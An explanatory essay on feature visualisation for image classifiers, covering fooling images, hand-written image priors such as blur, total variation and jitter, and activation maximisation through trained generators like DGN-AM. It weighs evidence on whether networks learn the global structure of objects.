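# Searching Realistic Images for What a Classifier Has Learned

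## Unrecognisable images and two explanations for them

An image classifier is a neural network that scores an image on each of a fixed set of classes, such as "jaguar" or "bell pepper". Engineers train it on labelled photographs, often from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Training produces millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them which features of a jaguar the jaguar score depends on. One way to find out is to keep the weights fixed, choose a class, and search for the picture that scores highest for it. If the score depends on the animal's shape, that shape should appear in the picture.

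When the search can change every pixel freely, it usually ends in coloured static or scraps of pattern repeated across the frame, which the classifier nonetheless labels with near certainty. The classifier may never have learned the structure of the object, or it may have learned it but also give high scores to images far from any photograph. The pictures are good evidence of how the network represents the class if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, they show little more than where the search happened to end.

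### How the search works

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With a_c(x) for the logit of class c on image x, the probability of the class is

p(c | x) = exp(a_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x)),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence in its label, and it is a relative quantity. Take three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0: the top class has a probability of about 67%. Push the other two logits down to −4 and −5, and the probability rises to 99.7%, though the raw score for the top class has not moved. A confidence of 99.99% means that one logit stands well clear of the rest. It need not mean that the image resembles the class, and the usual softmax has no output for "none of these".

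Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the reverse search its name, activation maximisation. In its plainest form it looks for

x* = argmax a(x),

the image x at which the activation a of a chosen unit is highest. The unit can be a class logit or any unit inside the network. For a deep network there is no formula for x*, so the search climbs towards it. It starts from some image, often a random one, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter a, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises a, and repeats:

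x_{t+1} = x_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t,

where ε is the step size. This is gradient ascent on pixels. Training uses nearly the same calculation, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. Erhan and colleagues also held the overall magnitude of the image fixed, since otherwise the activation of a simple linear unit could grow for ever just through larger pixel values.

Their networks were small and trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They maximised the logit minus a penalty on large pixel values, a_c(x) − λ‖x‖². They preferred the logit to the softmax probability because a search on the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' logits, as in the example with three classes. When they tried the probability,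 the pictures were less distinct. But the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) notes that a search for the highest "hartebeest" logit is likely to produce an image that also strongly excites the "impala" unit, because the two antelopes look alike.

AlexNet, the 2012 network used in most of the early experiments, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. Almost all settings of those numbers look like static. The settings that resemble photographs fill a very small part of the space, called the natural-image manifold, and plain gradient ascent does not keep the search on or near it. An image prior, written p(x), is any rule or model that constrains activation maximisation by favouring realistic images. The penalty on large pixel values is a weak prior, because a blank image satisfies it perfectly.

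### Confident labels for static

The question of what the unrecognisable pictures mean goes back to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran their search on two networks: LeNet, which reads handwritten digits from MNIST with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet, whose top guess was wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet photographs. They had hoped for recognisable pictures. Instead they got what they called fooling images, which people cannot recognise but the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence.

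Most of their searches used evolution instead of gradients. An evolutionary search keeps a population of images, randomly alters some of them, and retains those that improve, which here means raising the classifier's confidence in some class. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found so far for each class. In each round, it mutates a stored image and compares the result with the stored image for every class, replacing any that scored lower confidence for its class.

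The evolutionary search used two encodings, or ways of turning a list of numbers into a picture. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. The indirect encoding uses a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A CPPN combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so one mutation can change the whole picture, and it easily produces symmetry and repetition. CPPNs can also draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred CPPN pictures of nameable objects by selecting among them, and an ImageNet network often gave those pictures a label related to the breeder's own. So if evolution guided by the classifier's scores produced nothing recognisable, it was not because the CPPN encoding was unable to draw recognisable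 images.

On MNIST, both encodings produced images that look nothing like digits but reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. The CPPN images that LeNet labelled 1 did tend to have vertical bars, and those it labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

Results on ImageNet were more mixed. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% over the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. The network's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly, so the typical CPPN image scored about as high as a correctly labelled photograph. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the softmax probability, which produced a third kind of image, also mostly unrecognisable, with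 confidence reaching 99.99%.

The network's confidence stayed low for the dog and cat classes, and the paper gives two possible explanations. The network had seen far more dogs and cats than other things, so it may have overfit less on those classes. The other explanation is that the softmax forces the class probabilities to sum to one. Many of the classes are similar breeds, so a pattern that raises "Japanese spaniel" tends to raise "Blenheim spaniel" too, and neither can reach a high probability.

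A good part of AlexNet's apparent resistance to pure noise came from stopping the search early, so the figure of 21.59% is weaker evidence than it seemed that a classifier trained on a large and varied collection mostly resists such noise. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran the searches on AlexNet and got a similar median of 25.89% with the original budget of about 8,000 trial images per class. With 50,000 per class, the median rose to 99.91%. They also ran the searches on ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The median confidences over the 1,000 classes, in per cent, were as follows.

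| Classifier | Direct encoding, original budget | Direct encoding, extended | CPPN encoding, original budget | CPPN encoding, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89 | 99.91 | 90.81 | 99.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67 | 79.51 | 51.62 | 81.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08 | 99.49 | 79.48 | 92.41 |

ResNet-50 is the hardest of the three to fool, but it can still be fooled. The transformer is the easiest to fool with noise, even with the original budget. The 2014 result was therefore not specific to an early network, and a newer architecture does not by itself prevent the problem.

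### The repeated-parts test

Many of the CPPN images repeat a single motif. The encoding alone might explain this, since it readily produces repetition whether or not the classifier's score rewards it. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through the network again. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising the score.

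They took this as a sign that such networks learn low-level and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects. They reasoned that a network that had learned global structure should give an image a lower score for repetitions that photographs rarely contain, such as many pairs of fox ears or an endless grid of remote-control buttons, but AlexNet gave a higher one. Repeated fox ears had also appeared in the class images of Simonyan and colleagues, whose search used gradients on pixels and no CPPN, so the encoding cannot be the whole cause of the repetition.

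The observation is sound, but the inference from it is weaker than it seems. Suppose a classifier's fox score does depend on ears sitting above a muzzle and a muzzle in front of a body. The score would fall for a picture with twelve pairs of ears only if training had pushed it down for such pictures, and ImageNet has no class of many-eared things that the classifier must distinguish from foxes. A network can therefore register how an object's parts normally fit together without lowering the score for extra parts. The test also used only images that were already far from photographs, so the score's response to extra copies in them is poor evidence of how it responds to the arrangement of parts in a picture of an actual fox.

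The repetition may also come from the search rather than the classifier. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of a single whole one. They ask whether the network ever learned the whole pepper or only its shiny green skin, and point out that pixel-by-pixel changes are badly suited to producing a coherent object. Adding another patch of skin raises the score immediately, whereas assembling a whole pepper requires thousands of pixels to change together.

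### Missing structure and far-off class regions

The first explanation, missing structure, is that the classifier never learned some parts of the object, such as its overall shape. The standard example is a jaguar. If the spots on its coat are enough to distinguish it from the other 999 classes, training gives the network no reason to take account of its four legs. A search for the highest jaguar score will then return spots, and this strange image accurately shows what the network has learned.

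The other explanation is far-off class regions, which are sets of images unlike any photograph that the classifier still labels confidently. On this explanation, the jaguar score may well depend on the legs whenever the input is a photograph. But the classifier has to assign every possible array of pixels to some class, and a free search can find high-scoring images in regions where no training image determined what the score should be.

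The 2014 paper contains both ideas. The passage on repeated parts argues for missing structure. In the discussion at the end, though, what Nguyen and colleagues call their leading hypothesis is about regions, and it rests on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given an image x. All it needs for this is a set of boundaries that put the training images on the correct sides. The boundaries run on through the rest of the space, so the territory that belongs to "jaguar" can be vastly larger than the part of it that holds jaguars, and a point deep inside the territory, far from any boundary, gets a confident label however little it resembles a photograph. A generative model learns the joint probability

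p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x),

which includes p(x), the probability of meeting such an image at all. With p(x) in hand one could discount a confident label on an image that is itself wildly improbable. In 2014 no generative model could cope with images as large and varied as ImageNet's, so they had to leave the idea untested.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a mechanism for these regions. They argued that networks behave much like linear functions of their input, so when an image has very many pixels, small changes that each move the score in the same direction add up to a large one. They made fooling images for a convolutional network by drawing random noise and moving each pixel one step in the direction that raised the "airplane" score. A shallow softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, showed the same weakness even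 without this step. It gave confident wrong answers on 59.8% of plain noise images, with an average confidence of 70.8% in those mistakes. This supports the explanation based on far-off class regions, but not decisively, because a shallow model has also learned very little about the structure of objects. Their remark that RBF networks do not have this problem is stronger evidence, because the confidence of those networks fades with distance from the training data.

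Discriminative training can produce both faults. It does not reward a model for using features that are not needed to tell the classes apart, so the model might ignore a jaguar's legs. It also does not penalise high confidence on inputs that never occur in training, so the model can confidently label static as a jaguar. A classifier could therefore match only the spots and also label noise as a jaguar, so evidence for one fault is not evidence against the other. There is little dispute that far-off class regions exist, since each fooling image is a point in one. It remains unclear whether these regions are enough to explain the images or whether the structure is missing as well.

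The predictions come apart on realistic images. If the structure is missing, the classifier should go wrong on the natural-image manifold too: painting out a jaguar's legs in a photograph should leave its score about where it was, and a sofa in spotted cloth might well pass for the animal. A search that stays among realistic images should have no preference for whole jaguars over anything else with the right coat. If far-off class regions are the whole trouble, the score should fall when the legs go, a search confined to realistic images should come back with complete animals, and training that lowers confidence far from photographs should stop the fooling without any change in what the network has learned about legs. (Simply adding a class for fooling images and retraining, which Nguyen and colleagues tried, worked on ImageNet and failed on MNIST.)

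Nguyen and colleagues found that two ImageNet networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the CPPN images evolved on one of them. Between networks of different design, the agreement fell to about a fifth, still far above chance with 1,000 classes. So the patterns contain something that separately trained networks have learned to associate with the class. People who know the intended label can often see what it is, such as red stitching on white for the baseball or orange on blue for the starfish. This fits the missing-structure explanation quite well.

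The images that Gupta and colleagues made do not fit well with the explanation that a classifier matches local parts of the object. Their method starts from a black picture, changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel at a time, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. With between 1% and 4% of the pixels altered, the median confidence reaches 96.85% on AlexNet, 98.02% on ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16. Yet the images are nearly black with scattered coloured dots, and have no visible stitching or spots for the classifier to match. Perhaps the dots excite detectors of fine texture in ways that people cannot see, but in that case matching local parts of the object no longer explains much.

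### Stronger priors as a test

Some of the researchers behind the 2014 result soon helped propose another explanation for it. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune, Nguyen and colleagues presented the argument about the jaguar's spots and legs as the usual explanation, then proposed that the priors in earlier searches "may simply have been too weak".

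The point is easiest to see in logarithms. A search for an image that is both realistic and typical of its class tries to make

log p(x) + log p(y | x)

as large as possible. The second term can never exceed zero, and at a confidence of 99.99% it stands at −0.0001. Once an image is that confident, almost nothing more can come from the classifier. Among all the images that receive near-certain labels, static and photographs alike, the choice falls entirely to p(x). A search with no prior amounts to one in which every image is equally probable, so nothing favours the photograph, and there is vastly more static to run into. An unrecognisable result is what one should expect from such a search even if the classifier has learned the whole jaguar. (A search on the logit has no such ceiling, and can go on trading realism for a higher score.)

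Yosinski and colleagues supported this with pictures. They used a few hand-written rules, such as blurring and clipping faint pixels, to produce clearer images than before, including beetles whose structure spans more than 100 pixels of a 227-pixel frame. None of the rules contains information about beetles, so the long-range arrangement must have come from the classifier. They concluded that the weights encode the jaguar's spots and "to some extent also its four legs". They were right to qualify the claim, because they chose the published examples for being interpretable, and a few well-formed beetles do not settle how much structure the network has learned for the other classes.

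Fort and Whitaker's *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) took the same reply further, without a trained image generator. The method represents an image as a sum of layers at every resolution from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers at once, so broad shapes can form as easily as fine detail. In their set-up, searching over pixels directly produces noise. Random shifts, added pixel noise and averaging over several networks make the images slightly more orderly, and adding the layers produces coherent scenes, such as a volcanic eruption or a city street on a winter night. Their networks are versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and has no fixed set of classes, so the result does not transfer directly to an ImageNet classifier. But it does show that a network trained only to match images with captions can hold much large-scale structure that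 an unconstrained search never reveals. They also report that some CLIP models produced poor images for no obvious reason, so a failed search does not necessarily mean that the network lacks such structure.

The reply suggests testing the two explanations by restricting the search to realistic images and checking whether the structure appears. If a jaguar's legs appear even though the prior has no information about jaguars, the classifier supplied them, and the missing-structure explanation is wrong, or at least overstated, for that class. If the legs do not appear, the classifier may lack that structure, the prior may be unable to draw legs, or the search may have stalled.

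The difficulty grows with the strength of the prior. Simple rules such as blurring cannot add a leg to an image, but they also cannot keep the search very close to photographs. A model trained on photographs can keep it close, but may also add legs to anything with a spotted coat, regardless of the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues warn in the survey that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether a feature comes from the prior, the classifier or both. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) first ran the experiment with a trained generator in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Whole objects did appear, and they contrasted this result with the 2014 hypothesis that networks often ignore global structure.

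## Constraints written by hand

Before researchers used trained generators, they wrote rules by hand to keep the search close to images that resemble photographs. The rules are based on simple facts about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and extreme pixel values are rare. They are a crude substitute for p(x), but anyone can read them and check that they contain nothing about any particular object.

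### Penalties and corrections

The direct way to impose a rule is to write a function R(x) that is large for unrealistic images, and subtract it from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)].

Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a hand-written penalty, λ‖x‖², from the logit. Here R(x) = ‖x‖² takes the place of −log p(x), but it is not fitted to photographs. The researcher also has to choose the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against the activation.

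Yosinski and colleagues kept the idea but changed the mechanics. They used an operation r that takes an image and returns a slightly more regular one, and alternated it with the steps of gradient ascent:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where η is the step size. For simple penalties the two methods come to the same thing. A gradient step on λ‖x‖², for example, multiplies every pixel value by 1 − 2ηλ, which is itself an operation on the image. But r need not correspond to any penalty, so a researcher can try almost any image filter without first working out what it penalises. The search settles where the step and the correction cancel out. That point is not a peak of a(x), and its position depends on the settings.

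### What each rule removes

L2 decay is the multiplication just described, r(x) = (1 − θ)x, where θ is small. It stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. If θ is too large, the search fails, presumably because the image shrinks towards blankness faster than the gradient can build it up. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) instead penalised the sixth power of each pixel's magnitude, so doubling the magnitude multiplied the penalty by 64. They also added a hard upper limit, which was not enough by itself because pixels tended to saturate.

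Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. This removes fine static, but it also removes edges. Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization* that blurring at every step penalises high-frequency waves most. Sharp edges need those waves just as noise does, so the blur weakens both.

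Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Leaving out constants, the version of Mahendran and Vedaldi is

R(x) = Σ [(x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²]^(β/2),

where v and u are a pixel's row and column and the sum runs over all pixels and colours. The exponent β determines what happens to edges. Suppose brightness has to rise by 10 units along a row. With β = 1, a single jump of 10 costs 10 and ten steps of 1 also cost 10, so a sharp edge costs no more than a slope. With β = 2 the jump costs 100 and the slope still costs 10, so the search smears the edge out. But β = 1 has a fault of its own. Since only the total change counts, the cheapest arrangement can be to pack the change into tiny spots, and isolated spikes appeared when Mahendran and Vedaldi used this setting to reconstruct a photograph from a network's internal activations. Exponents of 1.5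 and 2 removed the spikes but left a blurrier picture. They settled on 2.

Jitter, which Mahendran and Vedaldi credit to *Inceptionism* (2015), by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka of Google, shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. The search then in effect maximises the average activation over all the shifts. This penalises patterns that excite the network only when their pixels line up with its sampling grid, but not a frog, which still excites the network after moving a few pixels. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures for AlexNet's "tree frog" class, jitter brought out larger and crisper structures. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, reports that adding jitter to total variation gave no visible improvement and did not fix the unnatural colours or the repeated fragments. Very large shifts would also stop the object's position in the frame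 from affecting the score.

Yosinski and colleagues used two clipping rules to reduce clutter. Even after decay and blurring, almost every pixel has some gradient, so the whole image fills with patterns that raise the activation slightly. One rule zeroes the pixels with the smallest magnitude, and the other zeroes those that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would take a separate run of the network for each of the 51,529 pixels, so they estimated it by multiplying a pixel's three colour values by their gradients, adding the products and taking the absolute value. Setting the threshold too high made the images harder to interpret under either rule. Clipping can also hide a weak dependence on the background, which is a drawback if the aim is to find everything that affects the score.

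### Why raw gradients favour fine detail

Most of these rules reduce high-frequency patterns, and there is no complete explanation for why the gradient contains so many. Olah and colleagues point to the way convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, either by moving filters several pixels at a time or by pooling, which keeps one value from each small block. When the gradient passes back through these steps, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard. This would also explain why jitter helps, since each shift moves the checkerboard to different pixels.

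Yosinski and colleagues suggest another cause. Broad, gradual changes of brightness carry far more energy in a photograph than fine ones. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge filters tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five tuned to the highest. For the next layer to use both kinds of information, its weights on the fine filters may have to be larger. The same weights multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels, so each step changes fine detail too much. They call this explanation tentative because it assumes that a filter's average activation represents its whole range.

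### Searching over waves and scales

The direction of a gradient step depends on which numbers describe the image, and these need not be pixel values. Olah and colleagues adjusted the waves instead, and wrote the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, w is a fixed weight for each frequency, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves up into pixels. The search can still reach every image, but it reaches some much more easily. Plain gradient ascent on z moves each wave in the picture w² times as far as ascent on pixels would. Olah and colleagues chose the weights to give all frequencies equal energy, which for photographs makes w roughly one over the frequency. A wave of ten times the frequency then moves a hundred times more slowly, so broad shapes can form before static covers them.

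Such a change of coordinates, known as preconditioning, leaves the peaks of a(x) in place but changes which ones the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it does more than speed up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent was still improving after very long runs, so it might eventually reach the same pictures, but the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other rule switched off.

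The recipe worked on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. But in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that it failed on newer classifiers, however many random shifts and rotations they added. On a vision transformer, it produced images with much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess with VGG, an older network that also uses pooling, so pooling cannot be the whole cause.

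Their remedy, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), is stricter than a change of coordinates. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches over the phases alone:

φ* = argmax E_τ[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))], with r = E|F(x)|,

where φ holds the phases, r the average magnitudes, and τ is a random crop with a little noise added. Static is now out of reach, because its energy is spread evenly over the frequencies. The rule still contains no objects, since the same magnitudes serve all 1,000 classes. Random phases with these magnitudes would give something like clouds, so it is too generous to claim, as Fel and colleagues do, that the constraint keeps the results "in the space of natural images".

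They made 500 images on each of three classifiers and ran them through six others. For images made on a ResNetV2, the six networks gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO images, and to between 20% and 64% of those made by the method of Olah and colleagues. For images made on a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%. The MACO images therefore contain patterns that many networks associate with the class. Transfer between networks does not prove that the images show whole objects, because the fooling images of 2014 also transferred at well above chance.

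More realistic images activated the model less. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the average logit rose from 5.12 to 11.7 as Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crop, its noise, and a mask that fades out unimportant areas. The images also moved further from photographs on both of their measures. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature, one that affects the score without belonging to the object, may require an image with an unnatural spectrum, so realistic images may leave such features out.

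The sum of layers in the method of Fort and Whitaker has the form

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)).

P_r is a picture of r by r pixels, "resize" enlarges it to 224 by 224, and tanh squeezes the total into the permitted range of colours. The finest layer alone could produce any image, so this rule also excludes almost nothing, but it changes the gradient. The gradient for one cell of a coarse layer is roughly the sum of the gradients for the pixels it covers, and a cell in a 7-by-7 layer covers 1,024 pixels. If their gradients have the same sign, the sum is large and the whole block changes together. If the signs alternate, as in a checkerboard, the gradients cancel. Static can therefore grow only in the finest layers, while a broad shape grows in many layers at once. This probably helps explain why the method works, though Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory.

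### What appeared without a trained generator

Yosinski and colleagues, whose beetles had parts that fitted together over long distances, used the same setting for most of the class images they published, with a blur of width 1 at every fourth step, a decay of 0.0001 and no clipping. This is almost entirely a blur. A blur treats each small neighbourhood the same way whatever the picture shows, so it can turn static into smooth blotches but cannot put legs on opposite sides of a body. That arrangement most likely came from the classifier, because hardly any smooth images look like beetles and one is very unlikely to arise by chance.

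The same reasoning applies to a result from Google in the same year. Mordvintsev and colleagues began with noise and required only that the image have statistics like those of photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The search produced recognisable bananas, but its dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The constraint did not specify arms, so they came from what the network had learned. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. The pictures are evidence that the network had learned how arms and dumbbells go together in a scene, and that it had not separated the dumbbell from the arm. They do not establish how much a missing arm would lower the score of a real photograph.

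Nguyen and colleagues got more coherent pictures in 2016 by changing where the search starts. They suspected that ordinary searches mix several kinds of picture, such as red peppers with green ones, or a cinema's façade with its rows of seats. Their method, multifaceted feature visualization, records the activations that each of a class's roughly 1,300 training photographs produces in a late layer of the network. It sorts the photographs into ten clusters by these activations, averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts a search from each blurry average. The results have more natural colours and more consistent layouts, and different kinds of pepper appear in separate pictures.

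These images are weaker evidence about the classifier than the beetles, because the average of 15 photographs of a class already contains a rough layout. Nguyen and colleagues raise the possibility that the search merely recovers one of the photographs from the blend. When they started from a mixture of two photographs, the result usually resembled one kind or the other, not a hybrid. But the details were often new: the number of ostriches changed, and a milk can came out smaller than the outline in the average. The strongest evidence against mere recovery came from the "ostrich" unit, which also responds to some other animals. A search that started from an average of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes still produced ostriches, which the starting image cannot have supplied.

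Fort and Whitaker's multi-scale method can generate images without starting from a photograph. They used three CLIP models together, one from OpenAI and two from the OpenCLIP project, all ViT-B/32 vision transformers, and ran 100 steps per image. Four runs with a caption about a volcanic eruption in Iceland produced four different scenes, each with a plume in a landscape. National flags were recognisable but, by their own account, far from perfect. They also generated images from a photograph's embedding, the 512 numbers to which CLIP reduces the photograph's 150,528 pixel values, and recovered much of its layout and style. Their claim that every discriminative model contains the seeds of a generative one goes well beyond what they showed with three closely related models.

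### Selection by eye and scattered parts

People chose nearly all of these pictures by looking at them. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings, reviewed the results and kept four combinations that complemented each other. They report that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of the published images, but they had picked those images and knew the answers, and a viewer who expects a beetle can find one in fairly vague shapes. Selection cannot put a beetle into an image, so the images still support the argument that the network learned some long-range structure. But selection hides how often the search fails, and for how many classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who avoided hand-picking units from the inner layers, found it difficult to attach a clear meaning to many of the patterns. Fort and Whitaker also show example images, along with a plot of one image's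 spectrum, but give no success rate.

Earlier pictures also often lacked global coherence. Nguyen and colleagues describe some with several ostrich heads and no bodies, or many pieces of lighthouse where a photograph would show one lighthouse. They traced part of this to the search, because a single step can both improve an existing ostrich and begin a new one elsewhere. They instead started with heavy smoothing, which tends to leave one blurry object in the middle, and then sharpened the centre more than the edges. This produced far fewer duplicates. Because the classifier had not changed, the result weakens the case that repeated parts show it has not learned what whole objects look like. But the method imposes a single central object, so its success is not evidence that the classifier scores one lighthouse higher than six.

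Fort and Whitaker still had to deal with this fault in 2025, and gave the caption "multiple exposure" a negative weight to stop images from stacking up. For the flags, they also gave "cohesive single subject" a positive weight. A classifier with fixed classes has no captions to weight.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions are the strongest evidence on the other side. Starting from noise and using their hand-written rules, they searched for an image that would produce the same activations as a photograph in a late layer of a network called VGG-VD. For a photograph of a monkey and another of a spoonbill, a wading bird, the search produced images with several copies of the animal or its parts at different positions and sizes. The network's representations of these scrambled pictures were nearly the same as those of the originals, and Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the two are equivalent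 to its deepest layers. If that holds for realistic images too, much of the arrangement of parts is lost before the network computes its class scores. However, the scrambled pictures are not realistic, so they could equally well be far from any realistic image and just happen to have nearly the same representation as a photograph.

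## Searching through a trained image generator

Hand-written rules control how neighbouring pixels relate and how strong each spatial frequency is, but they cannot express that a table lamp has one base under one shade. A network trained to generate realistic images can capture that kind of regularity. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues fed the output of such a generator into the classifier and searched over the generator's input instead of over pixels. They called the method deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM).

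### Climbing through two fixed networks

The generator G takes a code y, a list of 4,096 numbers in the standard version, and turns it into an image G(y). The classifier takes that image and returns Φ(G(y)), the activation of the chosen unit, such as the logit for "candle". The search looks for the code

ŷ = argmax [Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

It starts from a random code. Each step runs the code forward through both networks to get a score, then carries the gradient of the score back through the classifier to the pixels and on through the generator to the code. By the chain rule,

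∂Φ(G(y))/∂y = Jᵀ ∂Φ(x)/∂x, at x = G(y),

where ∂Φ/∂x is the pixel gradient that a free search would follow, and J records how much each pixel changes when each code value changes. Multiplying by Jᵀ filters the pixel gradient. Static mostly cancels, because no code value changes the picture in that pattern, whereas a component that matches something the generator can draw, such as a taller flame, gets through. The search then adjusts the code slightly and repeats. The weights of both networks never change.

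The penalty on ‖y‖ discourages extreme codes, and clipping sets hard limits. During the search, Nguyen and colleagues clipped each of a code's 4,096 values to the interval [0, 3σ], where σ is that value's standard deviation. They measured σ by running validation photographs through the network that had supplied the generator's training codes. The lower limit is zero because that layer of the network never outputs negative numbers. Clipping improved the images substantially. The search needs these constraints because G's training did not fix how codes should be distributed, so there is no ready formula for how plausible a code is and no standard way to draw one at random.

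### How the generator learned to draw

The generators came from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, who wanted to find out how much of a photograph survives in the layers of a classifier. They passed ImageNet photographs through the lower part of a fixed network, E, and trained G to redraw each photograph x from the resulting code y = E(x). For DGN-AM, E is the lower part of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The standard code comes from fc6, its first fully connected layer, where every value depends on the whole image. G's training minimises a sum of three terms:

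L = λ_img ‖G(y) − x‖² + λ_feat ‖C(G(y)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(G(y)).

The pixel term compares the drawing with the photograph directly. On its own it produces blur, because fc6 does not record the exact position of each fine detail, and the squared error is smallest when G averages all the likely positions. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's example of black and white stripes, a plain grey picture has half the Euclidean error of the correct stripes shifted by one stripe's width.

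The feature term compares the two images after a network C has processed them. Here C is CaffeNet up to pool5, the layer just before fc6. Its features change little when an image shifts slightly, but they are sensitive to sharp edges and texture. Used alone, the feature term leaves fine artefacts in the generated image, since many unnatural images have the same features as a given photograph. This also makes fooling images possible, so a generator trained only to match a classifier's features would have the same weakness.

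The adversarial term is meant to remove those artefacts. D is a discriminator, a network trained alongside G to tell drawings from photographs, and D(G(y)) is the probability D assigns to G's drawing being a photograph. G lowers its loss by raising that probability. Adversarial training tends to be unstable, and Dosovitskiy and Brox kept the pixel term partly because it made training steadier.

The discriminator is designed to check local statistics, and it averages its features over all positions before classifying an image as real or generated. For inverting AlexNet, it also received the code, but most of what G learned about the arrangement of parts probably came from being trained to match whole photographs.

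### Why the choice of layer matters

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained on codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers and from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. The convolutional codes typically produced repeated fragments, while the fully connected codes produced much more coherent objects. The best pictures came from fc6.

This reverses the usual ranking for redrawing photographs, where lower layers do better because they keep more detail. A real photograph supplies a complete and consistent code for redrawing, whereas activation maximisation has to build the code from scratch. Each value in a convolutional code describes one small patch, so the search tunes the patches separately, and nothing determines whether the whole picture should contain one robin or four. Changing an fc6 value can affect the number, position or size of an object, and all the pixels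 change to match. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to search because they contain many more numbers.

All of these runs used CaffeNet as the classifier, so the fragments are further evidence that repetition can come from the search. But coherent pictures are also weaker evidence about the classifier, because changing the code was enough to produce them.

### Whole objects and their scores

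With fc6 codes, DGN-AM produced table lamps, candles and small birds called bramblings that look close to photographs. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network captures much fine detail and global structure even at its output layer. In 2014, they had inferred the opposite from repeated parts. To check for copied training images, they compared the results with the nearest photographs of the same class, measured both in pixels and in eight layers of the network, and saw no sign of copying.

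The pictures alone do not establish the conclusion, because the generator might produce a whole candle even when the search is only for flame and wax. Nguyen and colleagues retrained classifiers on altered photographs to check for this.

Coherence also varies greatly between classes. They showed 120 randomly chosen pictures as well as their best ones, and many of the dog pictures are patches of fur with no standing animal. They traced this to the training photographs. Only 4% of the photographs of Irish terriers and 3% of those of tabby cats show what they call a canonical view, such as the whole animal standing, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings. A picture of fur may therefore represent its class quite well, but the claim about global structure rests mainly on classes whose photographs share one layout.

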